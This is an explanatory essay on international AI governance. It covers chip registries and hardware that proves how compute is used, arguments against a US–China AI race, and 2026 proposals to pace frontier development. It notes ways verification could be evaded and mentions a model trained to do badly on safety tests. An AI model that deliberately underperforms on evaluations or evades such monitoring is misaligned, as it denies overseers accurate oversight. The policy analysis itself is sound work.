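*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, most countries give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would allow a country to import advanced AI chips only if it regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. An International AI Agency would certify the regulations and monitor compliance.

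As modest first steps, each advanced chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a registry, and governments would track who held it and carry out random audits. Later, they could add security features to the chips. Companies planning a very large training run would have to notify their government, and might eventually need its approval. Belfield suggests that these controls could be easier to enforce than nuclear controls in one respect, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

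The American chip deals with Gulf states already use part of this idea, and G42's break with Huawei suggests that it can work. But the Gulf conditions mostly protect American technology, while Belfield's would also restrict dangerous AI development, including by allies.

China already limits purchases of American chips, so it would probably not accept inspections in order to get more of them. It would also be hard to cut the United States off from chips that its own companies design. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle withhold what those companies need, but they are unlikely to try while they depend on the United States for their defence. The agreement therefore seems better suited to governing other countries than to restraining China or the United States.

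Better algorithms would also weaken the system. Belfield discusses a threshold of 10^26 operations for closer scrutiny of training runs, and expects it to rise so that it covers only the largest models. But at the recent pace of algorithmic improvement, a model as capable as today's 10^26 model would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 operations in two years, and a rising threshold would miss it. Governments would have to accept that dangerous capabilities eventually spread, or keep extending the system to smaller training runs.

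### Chips that can prove how they are used

Inspectors who look closely enough to verify a promise may also learn how to copy the AI model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware for the checking instead. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that can examine all data going in and out.

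The second processor can sign a statement such as "this model used less than the agreed amount of compute" without revealing the model or the exact amount. Processors on thousands of chips can combine their records, so a developer could not hide a large run by dividing it up. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses for signing and can also destroy the chip. States could set the chips to refuse a very large training run unless several governments approve it.

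This would support two of MAIM's premises, because states could define the threshold precisely and check it without spies. State A could also show State B that its 3 million chips were serving customers. The design would be open source so that China, which was already suspicious of Nvidia's H20, could check it for hidden American controls. The chip tracking in the proposed Chip Security Act, by contrast, is a tool for American enforcement rather than mutual verification.

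Nobody has built the full system. The enclosure would have to resist a government that physically holds the chip and has plenty of time, and the factories that make the processors would also need monitoring. Compute is easier to measure than danger, because a developer might train a model to do badly on safety tests. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect the first ones to compromise on security.

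Existing chips are another gap. Suppose the world's compute doubles every year and all new chips include the device from tomorrow. After two years, old chips would still provide:

**1 ÷ 2² = 25% of all compute**

That would be more than enough for a secret frontier project, so governments would also need Belfield's registry and audits for several years. Belfield's agreement would work better with Petrie's chips, since inspectors would need to see fewer secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome verification but think states will not accept it without the threat of sabotage. Access to chips, which Belfield proposes, might be a less dangerous incentive, at least for countries that cannot make their own.

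### The case against racing

In their 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that racing is not in any country's interest. They think it would raise the risk of catastrophe and leave too little time for safety research, and that winning might not bring the dominance that supporters of racing expect. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

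*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) develops the argument for the US–China rivalry. The first risk is that the United States could lose the race. The second is that the race could cause a war, since governments might automate nuclear decisions to save time, or misjudge a balance of power that depends on software they cannot count. The third is that developers in a hurry could lose control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is set on racing yet, so American attempts to win could provoke it into competing.

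Supporters of racing can answer that slowing down also has a cost, because a less careful rival may win. Suppose that slowing down cuts the chance of losing control from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of a rival's victory from 30% to 40%. Slowing down is then better if:

**5 percentage points × harm from losing control > 10 percentage points × harm from a rival's victory**

In other words, losing control must be more than twice as bad as losing to the rival. That is clearly true if losing control means human extinction and the rival would leave the loser reasonably safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, and it includes such a "safe loss" among its possible outcomes. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, losing the race means complete domination, which makes restraint much harder. A credible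 American promise not to threaten China's survival could therefore reduce the pressure to race, even without limits on AI development.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If slowing down barely reduced the chance of losing control but greatly helped a rival, racing would look better. The case against racing therefore most strongly supports measures that bind both sides or that greatly improve safety with only a short delay.

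### Calls to pace frontier development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The debate intensified sharply in September, which Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who accused the company and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2023 had warned Congress against a pause, called for a slower pace of improvement.

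Amodei still opposes a general pause. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes him as wanting outside evaluators inside AI companies, common standards among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In November Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in rules that smaller competitors cannot afford, although a wait would also delay its own products.

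Members of Congress have gone further. Biddle mentions a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials had no quick, lawful way to cut power to a dangerous AI system. They also found that current proposals deal mostly with who should decide to stop such a system rather than how to stop it.

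If the United States alone adopted Amodei's waiting period, two 90-day waits a year would hold up AI-assisted research for about six months. Other research would continue, so the real delay would be shorter, but it could still erase much of the US lead, which has sometimes been only three months. Chip controls would slow China too, so the United States would lose less of its lead by waiting. But they would also give Beijing more reason to suspect that Washington wanted to slow only its rival.

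The waiting period might nevertheless make a threshold easier to recognise, because it would apply just before a new model begins to speed up AI research. Outside evaluators could confirm that a company was waiting. China would have little reason to trust evaluators American companies had chosen, but it might trust a joint team, or chips that could prove they were not being used to train the next model.
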